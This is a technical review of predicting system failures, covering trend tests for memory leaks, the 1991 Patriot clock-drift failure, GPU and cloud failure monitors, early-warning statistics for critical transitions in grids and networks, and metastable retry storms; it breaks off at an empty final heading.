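Suppose a server with 8 GB of memory uses 4.4, 4.6, 4.5, 4.9 and 5.0 GB in five hourly readings. Nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so the Mann-Kendall total is 8. The median slope is 0.15 GB an hour. With 3 GB still free, the forecast is

time to exhaustion = 3 / 0.15 = 20 hours.

Five readings are not quite enough to rely on. If the readings came in random order, a total at least this far from zero would occur about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The median protects the forecast against brief spikes. If a burst of work had pushed the third reading up to 6.5 GB, the slope would still be 0.15 GB an hour. But a small error in the slope greatly changes the predicted time until memory runs out. At 0.10 GB an hour the memory would last 30 hours, and at 0.20 only 15.

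A straight-line forecast is also inaccurate when the rate of resource use depends on what the system is doing. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* therefore sorts data from UNIX machines into several workload states and gives each state its own rate of resource use. If a server leaks 0.05 GB an hour at night and 0.5 GB an hour during the day, a forecast based on night-time readings would predict that 3 GB of free memory will last 60 hours, but at the daytime rate it would last six.

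Restarts can hide a trend. Suppose memory use climbs from 4 to 7 GB in hourly steps of 1 GB, a restart brings it back to 4 GB, and it climbs to 7 GB again. Sen's slope for all eight readings is only 0.33 GB an hour, so the last free gigabyte is forecast to run out in three hours when it will actually run out in one. The trend is also no longer significant under the Mann-Kendall test. Using only the readings since the latest restart solves this, but the monitor then has few readings in the first hours.

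Noise can cause the Mann-Kendall test to detect a false trend or miss a real one. *A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) accepts a trend only if two of three further tests agree. A real trend does not necessarily end in failure. For example, a program filling a fixed-size cache uses more memory each hour until the cache is full. *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) found rising memory use in every application it tested, but treats this as preliminary evidence.

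### Software aging and preventive restarts

Memory leaks are only one cause of software aging. Castelli (2001) also lists unreleased file locks, tasks that never end, fragmented storage, corrupted data and rounding errors that add up.

The standard remedy is to restart the program before it fails. In *Software rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues define rejuvenation as stopping a program in an orderly way and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. They recommend restarting a server this way at regular intervals, when it is least busy. Huang had observed aging in telephone billing software, which crashed or hung after running for a long time.

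Restarting a program at fixed intervals requires no forecast. A restart removes the accumulated damage but leaves the fault in place, so the wear begins again. *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net* (Garg, Telek and colleagues, 1995) describes restarts as preventing "or at least" postponing a crash. Because each restart interrupts the service, a forecast is useful: it lets operators restart only when they need to. A server expected to run out of memory in 20 hours, for example, can usually wait until night. The program must first save anything it holds only in memory, or the restart will cause an irreversible loss.

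### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, traced the failure to a rounding error that grew the longer the battery's computer ran.

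After the radar detects a missile, the computer uses the missile's speed and the time to predict where it will appear next, and searches only a window around that point, called the range gate. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count with only 24 bits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost a little time on every tick. GAO's figure for the time lost over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, works out to about 0.000000095 seconds per tick.

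| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army had enough data to forecast the failure two weeks before it happened. On 11 February, its Patriot Project Office received Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift in the range gate after eight hours of running. The system loses a Scud when the shift reaches 50%. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, the limit is

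8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours.

Nobody at the project office made this calculation. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but gave no number of hours. They presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

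The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started no later than the day of the warning. It had passed the 20-hour limit about 80 hours before the attack. The crew could have reset the clock by rebooting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Three reboots a day would have kept the shift at or below 20%, with less than five minutes of daily downtime. The warning came four days before the attack, but it didn't include a run-time limit, so the crew had no way to tell that it applied to them.

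The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. It had been in Saudi Arabia since 24 February, according to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). US commanders had also decided not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. In Salfner, Lenk and Malek's terms, the clock error was an undetected error, and an audit comparing the computer's converted time with an accurate clock would have revealed it.

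### Warning times in a cloud telephone service

The Patriot forecast needed only one measurement and one known limit. In a cloud service, hundreds of measurements may change before a failure, and most have no fixed limit, so researchers train models to recognise the patterns that precede failures. PreMiSE, the monitor for an internet telephone service, is an early example. Mariani and colleagues timed it in 18 runs, each with a different combination of fault and growth pattern. They counted the service as failed when it crashed or when fewer than 60% of calls succeeded for five minutes.

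They recorded four intervals: from the start of the fault to the general alert, from the start of the fault to the alert that identifies the type of failure, and from each alert to the failure. The table shows three of these intervals for five of the runs.

| Fault | Fault to general alert | General alert to failure | Specific alert to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory leak, constant | 5 min | 56 min | 41 min |
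| Excessive workload, growing exponentially | 30 min | 80 min | 65 min |
| Packet loss, constant | 30 min | 85 min | 50 min |
| Packet corruption, growing exponentially | 30 min | 48 min | 23 min |
| Process using up the processor, constant | 45 min | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |

The 48-minute minimum that Mariani and colleagues report therefore holds only for general alerts. An operator who needs to know what to repair may have 23 minutes. The lead time also depends on how quickly a fault grows. For delayed network packets, it was 132 minutes when the fault was constant and 59 minutes when it grew exponentially. The processor fault had not caused a failure when the 12-hour runs ended, so its true lead time is unknown.

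PreMiSE's 98.8% precision and recall may be too high. The model uses 90-minute windows that start five minutes apart, so neighbouring windows share 85 minutes of data. The researchers split these windows into training and test sets, apparently without keeping windows from the same run together, so PreMiSE may have trained on near-copies of its test data. More convincingly, it correctly classified all 144 samples from fault-free runs with calling patterns unlike those in training.

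### Persistence and cooldown

A model that scores a system every few minutes will sometimes produce a high score by chance. An N-of-K rule filters out these spikes by raising an alarm only if at least N of the latest K scores exceed the threshold. With a 3-of-5 rule, two high scores among the latest five are not enough to raise an alarm. PreMiSE requires four matching predictions in a row, which is a 4-of-4 rule. Because it makes one prediction every five minutes, the rule adds at least 15 minutes of delay. The specific alerts came 15 to 35 minutes after the general ones.

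The number of consecutive failure predictions required before an alarm, N, can matter as much as the choice of model. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* tested another monitor on the same telephone service. When the monitor required three consecutive predictions of failure for the same machine, precision was 0.61 and recall 0.92. Requiring a fourth raised precision to 0.88 and cut recall to 0.58. The IBM tool that Mariani and colleagues tested required a measurement to be abnormal in three of the last six intervals, and its alarms predicted none of the failures.

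A cooldown blocks repeat alarms for a set time after the first one, so a GPU that overheats all afternoon produces one alarm instead of hundreds. The cooldown should apply separately to each device and type of fault, because otherwise an alarm about one problem could block the first alarm about another.

### Falcon: one model for each type of fault

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, combined both rules in Falcon, a monitor for GPUs in a ByteDance cluster. A single faulty GPU can hold up a training job that runs on thousands of them. Operators can replace the GPU, but the job loses any work it has not saved.

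Falcon uses 54 measurements, such as temperature, power use and counts of memory errors, which the cluster records once a minute. A hot GPU may be faulty or just busy, so Falcon compares each GPU with the others on the same machine that are running the same task. It fills gaps in the readings by interpolation and records how much was missing, so that the model can distinguish estimates from measurements.

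Different faults have different early signs. Overheating shows up as a sustained rise in temperature, while memory faults produce sudden bursts of error reports. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a separate model for each of four fault types to estimate the probability that a repair ticket for that fault will follow within six hours. They also chose the threshold, N, K, and the cooldown separately for each fault. They trained on older data and tested on newer data, which avoids the overlap problem in the PreMiSE evaluation.

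An alarm counted as correct if the ticket followed within 48 hours, the period that ByteDance's operators considered useful for inspecting a GPU or moving its work. The researchers compared methods by F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when both are high. The counts in the next table are the smallest that fit the published ratios.

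| Fault | Failures detected | Recall | Precision | F1 | Median lead time of detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 12 of 15 | 0.800 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 23.02 hours |
| Remapping failure | 11 of 26 | 0.423 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 22.00 hours |
| Uncorrected memory errors | 2 of 6 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 17.34 hours |
| Unknown power error | 7 of 10 | 0.700 | 0.219 | 0.333 | 35.57 hours |

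Falcon had the highest F1 of the five methods tested for every fault, but it detected only 32 of 57 failures and raised 40 false alarms. Its forecasts covered six hours, but the median first alarm came more than 17 hours before the ticket for every fault, so an alarm is not a reliable sign that the GPU will fail within six hours.

The effect of the N-of-K rule is clearest for remapping failures, in which a GPU cannot replace a defective part of its memory with a spare. Removing the rule raised recall from 0.423 to 0.692, but lowered precision from 0.611 to 0.290 and F1 from 0.500 to 0.409. The monitor found seven more failures and raised 37 more false alarms. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but if a missed failure is irreversible and a false alarm leads only to an inspection, the monitor may be better without the rule, despite its lower F1.

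The cooldown test is harder to interpret. Recall for remapping failures fell from 0.423 to 0.192 without the cooldown, but removing a cooldown can only add alarms, which cannot lower recall. The researchers probably retuned the other settings for this version, in which case the result does not isolate the cooldown's effect. The evidence for separate models is also mixed. One shared model had lower F1 for three of the faults but the same results for the unknown power error.

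Two of the rival methods show why F1 and lead time need to be read together. ChatTime, a large model trained on many kinds of time series, gave a longer median warning of remapping failures than Falcon, 27.50 hours against 22.00. But it detected fewer failures than Falcon, and its precision was 0.182, so more than four in five of its alarms were false. An LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, had an F1 of 0.495, almost the same as Falcon's. It detected 23 of the 26 failures, with 44 false alarms and a median warning of 2.75 hours. For operators who can move a job in an hour, that could be more useful than a day's notice of fewer than half the failures.

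ByteDance then ran a version of Falcon that predicts remapping failures on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs for one month. After each alarm, operators cleared the machine of work and tested it, so the researchers tuned this version for precision. It issued at most one alarm per machine every 48 hours. Engineers confirmed 40 of the 50 alarms, a precision of 80%. ByteDance keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the recall.

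### Lead times that leave out missed failures

A median lead time calculated only from detected failures makes a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor warns of four failures 30, 20, 2 and 1 hours ahead. Its median lead time is 11 hours. If it missed the last two failures, the median would rise to 25 hours, even though the monitor would detect only half as many failures.

Falcon's lead times cover only the failures it detected, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The 17.34-hour lead time for uncorrected memory errors comes from two failures, and the other four had no valid warning. If missed failures count as zero hours, the median lead time is zero for this fault and also for remapping failures, because Falcon missed 15 of those 26.

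The 48-hour limit also inflates the lead times. A single alarm at a random moment in the 48 hours before a failure would have a median lead time of 24 hours, slightly more than Falcon achieved for three of its four faults. A long lead time is therefore evidence of skill only if precision is also good. A more informative measure is the share of all failures that the monitor warned of early enough for a response. For a repair that takes four hours, this would be the share of all failures, detected or missed, that had at least four hours' warning.

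These results also provide little evidence of how well monitors predict unfamiliar faults. Dória and Campos note that few studies test whether the warning signs of one set of failures apply to another, and that suitable failure data are scarce. PreMiSE was trained on the same types of fault that it later had to predict. The monitor in *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* avoids this dependence by learning only from normal operation, but its best balance of precision and recall was 0.65 and 0.92, respectively. Sun and colleagues excluded types of fault with too few examples or without continuous measurements before the fault. None of Falcon's four models covers software faults, which accounted for 46% of the cluster's repair tickets.

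## Statistical signs that a system is losing stability

When a system is losing stability, its response to small disturbances is more useful evidence than its average behaviour. Its normal state usually changes little before it tips into a different one, as *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* notes, so averages give little warning. Methods for forecasting gradual wear may not work either, because they need a measurement that drifts towards a limit or examples of earlier failures, and the system may provide neither.

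### Critical slowing down in a linear model

Let *x* be the distance between a measurement and its normal value. In the simplest model of a stable system, *x* shrinks at a rate proportional to its size while random noise keeps disturbing it:

d*x*/d*t* = −*kx* + noise.

The constant *k* is the recovery rate. Without further noise, a share exp(−*kt*) of any disturbance remains after time *t*. Half of a disturbance is gone after about 42 seconds if *k* is 1 per minute, and after about seven minutes if *k* is 0.1 per minute. At *k* = 0 disturbances no longer fade, and below zero they grow, so the system leaves its normal state. Critical slowing down is the fall in *k* toward zero.

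Two statistics reveal a falling *k* even if nobody disturbs the system on purpose. One is autocorrelation, the correlation between readings taken a time *d* apart. By the second reading, a share exp(−*kd*) of the first deviation remains, and the noise added since then is unrelated to it. Therefore

autocorrelation = exp(−*kd*).

The other is the variance *v*, the average squared deviation. In a short time Δ*t*, recovery reduces the variance by 2*kv*Δ*t* and noise of strength σ adds σ²Δ*t*. The variance settles where the two are equal:

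*v* = σ² / (2*k*).

The table gives both statistics for *d* = 1 and σ = 1.

| Recovery rate *k* | Time to lose half a disturbance | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5 |

When *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, brought these ideas together and argued that the same signs should appear in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate, whatever the details of each system. Their derivation uses separate shocks at regular intervals. With one shock per time unit, the variance in the example above would grow only 4.8-fold. In their simulation of a harvested population, raising the maximum harvest rate from 1 to 2.6, close to the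 point of collapse, increased the correlation between successive states from 0.76 to 0.90 and the standard deviation from 0.016 to 0.091, a 32-fold increase in variance.

The first of the two boundaries is the point where *k* reaches zero. An operator may still be able to push the system back after that, so it is not the point of no return. The system can also tip before *k* reaches zero, because the range of states from which it recovers usually shrinks as *k* falls, and ever smaller shocks are enough to push it out of that range.

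### Detrending, windows and rank tests

Researchers usually look for these signs in three steps. First, they subtract any slow trend from the measurements. Then they slide a window along the record and calculate the variance and autocorrelation inside it at each position. Finally, they test whether these values rise over time, usually with Kendall's τ, which is the Mann-Kendall total divided by the number of pairs. A τ of 1 means that every value is higher than all the earlier ones. For the five memory readings from the earlier Mann-Kendall example, τ is 8/10, or 0.8. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) illustrates methods of this kind on simulated ecological data.

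Choices at each step can change the result. Without detrending, a steady memory leak would raise both the variance and the autocorrelation within a window, even if the system were not losing stability. But subtracting a trend line that follows the data too closely also removes the slow swings that the method is meant to detect.

A short window gives noisy estimates. In the linear model, the relative error of a variance estimated from a window of length *T* is roughly √(2/*kT*). For a window of 50 time units, this is 20% when *k* is 1 and over 60% when *k* is 0.1. Because *k* falls as the system nears tipping, the estimate is least reliable when the system is closest to tipping. A window of 500 units would bring the error back to 20% when *k* is 0.1, but it would average over a period in which *k* may have changed. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*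 advises relating the window's length to the system's response time.

In *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* (2025), the results depended on the window length. The researchers warmed populations in stages and expected them to reach a tipping point on day 60. They sampled every three days and used 15-day windows, then repeated the analysis with 6-day and 30-day windows. The 6-day results somewhat resembled the 15-day ones. With 30-day windows, many of the statistics fell over time, although in theory they should have risen. The researchers suspect the 30-day results are unreliable because a window that long left them with only ten observations.

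The rank test has two weaknesses. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the calculated values drift smoothly up or down even when *k* is constant, and a significance test that treats them as independent will produce too many false positives. Kendall's τ also does not measure the shape of a rise. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) points out that it may miss an accelerating change, the pattern theory predicts near a tipping point.

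### From lakes to engineered networks

Most early tests of the idea were in ecology. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one of the few on a whole ecosystem. The researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete.

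*Network Critical Slowing Down* (Pirani and Jafarpour, 2022) applies the idea to swarms of robots and to coupled oscillators, a simple model of power grids. Two coupled oscillators stay in step as long as their natural frequencies don't differ by more than the coupling can hold. If *r* is the difference between their frequencies divided by the largest difference the coupling can hold, the paper's equations give a recovery rate proportional to √(1 − *r*²).

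Under this formula, a warning can come late because most of the increase in variance occurs near the limit, when an operator has little room left to act. The recovery rate is 0.98 of its maximum at 20% of the limit and still 0.60 at 80%. With constant noise, the variance at 80% is therefore only 1.6 times its value at 20%. At 99%, it is seven times its value at 20%.

### Power grids

Voltage collapse is a natural test case. As demand rises, the voltage at the receiving end of a power line becomes more sensitive to small changes in load, until the line reaches the most power it can deliver and the voltage collapses. Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions*, studied which measurements show that collapse is near. They derived formulas for three small grids and simulated larger ones, including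 a standard model of the New England grid with 39 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads connect), and compared each statistic at different load levels.

| Model | Rose well before the limit | Rose late, erratically or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| One generator connected to a large grid | Variance and autocorrelation of the generator's angle and speed | Variance of the generator's voltage, which fell until close to the limit |
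| One generator and one load | Variance of the load's voltage | Autocorrelation of the load's voltage, which stayed at zero |
| Generator, load and large grid | Variance of the load's voltage | Variance of the generator's angle and speed |
| New England grid | Variance of bus voltages | Variance and autocorrelation of generator angles and speeds |

Voltage variance gave a good warning in every model except the first. In the third model, the variance of the generator's angle and speed could fall almost to zero just before the limit, then rise sharply within a very narrow range of load. An operator watching only the generator would have concluded that the grid was becoming steadier. In a similar model with two generators, the autocorrelation of speed rose for one generator and fell for the other.

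For the generator connected to a large grid, the statistical signs appeared earlier than a warning based on the model's equations. Engineers can use those equations to calculate the frequency at which the generator should swing after a disturbance, which falls to zero near the load limit. Between 20% and 80% of the limit, this frequency changed by a factor of only 1.28, while the autocorrelation of the generator's angle and speed grew at least fourfold. The frequency did not halve until the load was within 3.4% of the limit.

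That result depended on the spacing of the readings. Because the generator swings as it recovers, its autocorrelation oscillates as it decays instead of falling smoothly. Ghanavati and colleagues used a spacing of 0.1 seconds, about a quarter of the shortest swing. At 0.3 seconds, the autocorrelation of the generator's angle first fell and then rose as the load increased.

Podolsky and Turitsyn (2013) are more optimistic in *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability*. They simulated the New England grid and a 57-bus grid with load changes that persist for a while, which they consider more realistic than noise that is unrelated from one moment to the next. In their calculations, fluctuations grow in proportion to 1/*k*³ instead of 1/*k*. Slow fluctuations in the New England model were more than ten times larger near the limit than far from it, and readings from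 a single bus were enough to show this. They conclude that operators could detect that a grid is approaching the limit well before it collapses.

Their simulations only weakly support the claim that the change is visible "well before" the limit, because they compared one operating point near the limit with one far away and did not show when the change becomes visible between them. Ghanavati and colleagues found that, for the generator connected to a large grid, Podolsky and Turitsyn's formula holds only within 0.1% of the limit.

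Both teams used equations and simulated grids rather than measurements from real ones. Ghanavati and colleagues also kept the noise constant as the load rose, whereas in a real grid a windy afternoon could raise the variance by itself. They measured how early a warning came by load rather than time. A warning at 80% of the limit leaves two hours if demand takes that long to reach 100%, but if a storm cuts a power line, the limit may immediately drop below the current load.

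### Synchronisation from a few nodes

A large network may have too many parts to monitor. In *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, Kato and Masuda (2026) tested whether monitoring three to five oscillators is enough to predict when a network of 43 to 217 will start to synchronise. Synchronisation can be harmful, as when pedestrians fall into step and make a bridge sway. Kato and Masuda ran 900 simulations on nine networks, slowly strengthening the coupling between oscillators until the network synchronised.

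They compared three signals: the average synchrony among the watched nodes, the variance of that synchrony, and the variance of each node's position in its cycle after removing its steady rotation. An automatic detector fitted a straight line and an accelerating curve to each signal, and raised an alarm when the curve fitted clearly better three times in a row. The table shows how often the alarm came before the transition.

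| Nodes watched | Average synchrony | Variance of synchrony | Variance of individual nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best nodes, chosen near the transition | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Best nodes, chosen halfway to the transition | 56% | 2% | 88% |
| Nodes with the most connections | 76% | 5% | 91% |
| Random nodes | 38% | 2% | 82% |
| Nodes with the fewest connections | 9% | 0% | 35% |

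The variance of synchrony worked perfectly when the researchers monitored every node, but almost never when they monitored only a few. A signal validated on complete data can therefore fail in a system with partial monitoring. The variance of individual nodes was much more reliable when only a few were monitored, even if those nodes were picked at random.

With the best nodes, half of the successful alarms based on the variance of individual nodes came before the coupling reached 63% of its critical strength. For alarms based on average synchrony, the figure was 70%. But Kato and Masuda chose these nodes by observing the whole network at 90% of the critical strength, which is later than most of the alarms. An operator could not do this on the first approach to a transition, so the rows for random and well-connected nodes better indicate what a new monitor could achieve.

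Every simulation ended in synchronisation, so the study could not measure false alarms. The detector raised no alarm in at least 95% of the runs where the variance of synchrony, measured from a few nodes, showed no clear rise. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about false alarms. The study also covers only the onset of synchronisation, whereas grid operators fear its loss.

### Transitions without warning

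A single large shock can tip a system that is still far from instability. In that case *k* does not fall beforehand, so the variance and autocorrelation need not rise. Analysis of earlier fluctuations cannot predict such shifts, which Scheffer and colleagues include in their account of how systems change state.

Conditions can also change too quickly for the signs to develop. In the linear model, the variance takes time to reach its new level after *k* changes. If *k* drops suddenly from 1 to 0.1, the variance eventually grows tenfold, but it has grown only 2.6 times after one time unit and 6.7 times after five. A system that tips before the variance reaches its new level shows only part of the increase.

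In *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024) studied a laser that switches on when the power supplied to it passes a threshold. They briefly changed the light lost inside the laser and measured how long each response lasted. With the power held constant, the response was longest at the threshold, as theory predicts. When they raised the power steadily, the longest response came after the threshold, when the laser was already switching on, so the slowing gave no warning. For the three ramp speeds illustrated, theory put this delay at 1.6%, 3.2% and 6.4%, in partial agreement with the measurements.

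The direction of change mattered too. When the researchers lowered the power until the laser switched off, the response lengthened before the threshold. The effect was visible despite the noise, but individual responses varied so much that the team had to average 10 to 40 of them for each point on the ramps. This averaging would not work for an irreversible failure, because it requires repeating the transition.

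Some systems collapse without visible warning signs even when conditions change slowly. Ghanavati and colleagues cite two studies of ecological models in which warning signs appeared in few or none of the variables. The study of Hawaiian honeycreepers looked for rising autocorrelation, variance and skewness (lopsidedness) in population estimates for two endangered bird species and found no evidence of slowing down. The populations may not have been approaching a tipping point, or the record may have been too short or noisy to show one.

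### False signs and selection bias

The variance also rises when the disturbances get stronger. In the formula σ²/(2*k*), doubling the noise σ quadruples the variance even if the recovery rate *k* is unchanged. Autocorrelation helps distinguish stronger disturbances from slower recovery, because in the linear model it depends only on *k* and the spacing of the readings. But autocorrelation also rises if the disturbances themselves begin to last longer, even when recovery has not slowed.

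Requiring both variance and autocorrelation to rise would avoid many false alarms, but it would also discard some good warnings. In Ghanavati and colleagues' model with one generator and one load, the variance of the voltage was the most useful measurement. It rose as collapse approached because the voltage became more sensitive to the load, while the autocorrelation stayed at zero. This was not critical slowing down by their definition, because the recovery rate never changed.

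Even genuine slowing down does not always lead to irreversible failure. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signs also appear before thresholds where a system changes quickly but smoothly, without jumping to a different state. Reversing the change in conditions would then restore the old state. An operator therefore cannot tell from an alarm based on these signs whether the coming change is irreversible.

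Selection bias makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers often start with a system known to have collapsed and then search its records for warning signs. Such a study can measure recall but not precision or the false alarm rate. If the variance rose before 8 of 10 collapses, the recall would be 80%, even if the variance also rose in hundreds of systems that kept running.

Studying only systems that collapsed can also create the signs. A stable system with a constant *k* may still tip after an unlucky series of shocks in the same direction. The record of its last days will show large deviations that did not fade, because a system that had returned to normal would not have collapsed. These deviations raise the variance and autocorrelation even though the system never lost stability. Inferring a loss of stability from them is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, which treats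 evidence that fits an explanation as proof of it without asking how often the same evidence would arise by chance.

To avoid both problems, researchers need records from comparable systems that did not collapse, chosen without regard to the outcome. The lake experiment had one such comparison. In the grid and synchronisation studies, researchers changed the load or coupling deliberately, so the results did not come from chance collapses. But these researchers did not test how often the signs appear when no transition is coming.

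### Combining nodes and testing recovery directly

Combining measurements from several parts of a system can make estimates less noisy. If five nodes had independent noise, averaging their variances would reduce a 63% error to 28%. But nodes in a network influence each other, so the improvement is usually smaller.

Which nodes a monitor tracks can matter more than how many it tracks. In *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks*, MacLaren, Kundu and Masuda (2023) simulated networks in which some nodes tip earlier than others. Small groups of nodes often predicted the next transition at least as well as the whole network did. One of their methods selects, from the nodes that have not yet tipped, the five that receive the strongest combined influence from their neighbours, since these are likely to tip next. The best group depended on the direction of the transition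 and on how many nodes had already tipped, so a monitor would have to keep updating its selection.

Operators can also measure the recovery rate directly. Scheffer and colleagues point out that a very small deliberate disturbance is enough and does not risk tipping the system. Because the operator knows the size and time of the disturbance, a change in the background noise is less likely to cause a false alarm. Pirani and Jafarpour propose such a test for oscillators and swarms. Engineers could test software in a similar way by timing how long a busy server takes to clear a brief burst of requests.

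None of these studies tested the signs on production software or AI agents, and success in a lake or a simulated grid is not evidence that the signs would work there. The theory requires a normal state that the system returns to, frequent small disturbances, and conditions that change slowly compared with the recovery time. A web service under steady traffic might meet these requirements between software updates, though its daily traffic cycle would complicate the detrending. The theory is harder to apply to an AI agent, because each action changes the situation for the next one and there may be no normal state to return to. Researchers would first have to find a measurement of the agent's behaviour for which a recovery rate makes sense.

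## Overload that keeps itself going in distributed software

A metastable failure, in which overload outlasts its trigger, can bring down a web service that has shown no gradual loss of stability. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term and observed that a system's past gives no sign of these failures, which are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. A monitor that learns from earlier failures, as Falcon does, may therefore have nothing to learn from. The alternative is to work out from the system's design where overload becomes self-sustaining, then track how close the running system is to that point.

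### A retry storm on one server

The best-known metastable failure is the retry storm. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates one on a single server that handles 10 requests a second on average, while clients send 9.5 a second. A client that gets no answer within nine seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The old copy stays in the queue, so the server still spends time on it.

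After 200 seconds the load jumps to 20 requests a second, and at 400 seconds it returns to 9.5. The storm develops in four steps:

1. The queue grows by about 10 requests a second.
2. Once 90 requests are waiting, a new one waits 90/10 = 9 seconds, and clients start to time out.
3. Each request can now lead to four attempts, so even the normal load can produce up to 4 × 9.5 = 38 attempts a second.
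4. The server still completes 10 requests a second, but most of the answers come too late to be of use.

The queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would have drained in about 200 seconds, at 0.5 requests a second. Throttling the load to 8 requests a second after the spike drained the queue quickly, but it required rejecting about one request in six.

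A service in a retry storm has crossed the first of the two boundaries, because it will stay down for a long time unless someone intervenes. It has not passed a point of no return, because throttling brings it back. Any irreversible damage comes from what clients lose during the storm, such as a reading that a sensor discards after four failed attempts to send it. A human operator cannot react fast enough to prevent the storm, because the spike takes only about nine seconds to turn an empty queue into a nine-second wait.

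### Queue and retries as a Markov chain

Alvaro and colleagues model the server as a continuous-time Markov chain, which stays in each state for a random time and then moves to a neighbouring state. A state consists of the number of requests at the server and the number of failed requests waiting for a retry.

Each waiting request returns to the queue once every 12 seconds on average, so six of them add 0.5 requests a second. This raises the load from 9.5 requests a second to the capacity of 10. With more than six waiting, the queue tends to grow.

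New requests are more likely to fail when the queue is longer. The server finishes 90 requests in nine seconds on average, but the number varies. By the paper's formula, a new request has about a 6% chance of timing out when 75 requests are waiting, 53% at 90, and over 85% at 100. At the published rates, the tipping point is about 75 requests at the server and six waiting for a retry. Beyond it, new failures add retries faster than the server can clear the extra work.

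This first version of the chain did not match the detailed simulations, so the researchers adjusted two of its parameters until it did. The best fit had a load of 9.43 and a timeout of 10.54 seconds, which moves the calculated tipping point to about 90. The adjustment may partly explain why the paper gives the critical queue length as about 100 in the introduction, 65 and 75 in the overview, and 90 in the experiments. The figures also measure different things, with 65 and 100 referring to the number of requests waiting at a given moment and 75 and 90 to the largest queue the server allows. An engineer who wants an alarm threshold would have to calculate it for their own system.

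To define metastability exactly, Alvaro and colleagues use escape probabilities. The escape probability of a state is the chance that the system, having left that state, reaches a given set of other states before it comes back. Let "low" be the state with no requests and no retries, and "high" the state with both at their maximum. The system is metastable if

*N* × *p*between / *p*into ≪ 1,

where *N* is the number of states, *p*between is the larger of the escape probabilities from low to high and from high to low, and *p*into is the smallest probability, for any other state, of reaching low or high before returning to itself. In other words, the system soon ends up in one of the two conditions from anywhere else, and then rarely switches. A server without retries never behaves like this. If the load is below its capacity, only the low state attracts the system, and if the load is above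 capacity, only the high state does.

Alvaro and colleagues proved that a full queue in their model eventually drains with probability 1, so the high state is not absorbing and the practical problem is how long recovery takes. The expected recovery time from any state is the average time spent there plus the expected recovery time from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. This gives one linear equation per state. A queue of up to 100 with up to 20 waiting retries needs about 2,100 equations, which a computer can solve in a few minutes.

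Near metastability the equations become numerically unstable, so the researchers also use the eigenvalues of the matrix of transition rates. One eigenvalue is always zero. If a second is close to zero, the system has two long-lasting conditions, and the inverse of that eigenvalue approximates the time the system takes to leave the less persistent one. An eigenvalue of 0.001 per second would correspond to about 1,000 seconds. In the example, the second eigenvalue is close to zero at a load of 9.5 and well away from zero at 8. This rare switching between two conditions differs from critical slowing down, in which recovery weakens within one condition.

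The method found a less obvious danger in a system of two servers, based on an industrial service. The first server received only 0.5 requests a second, and the second could handle 2.8. A plot of the system's average movements looked stable at first glance, but the mixing time, a measure of how long the system takes to forget its starting state, was 10 million seconds, or almost four months. This figure is better read as a sign of metastability than as a forecast of a four-month outage. The result is less surprising given the retry settings. The first server allowed five retries and the second three, so one request could lead to as many as 6 × 4 = 24 attempts. At 0.5 requests a second, that makes up to 12 attempts a second.

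### What a live monitor can measure

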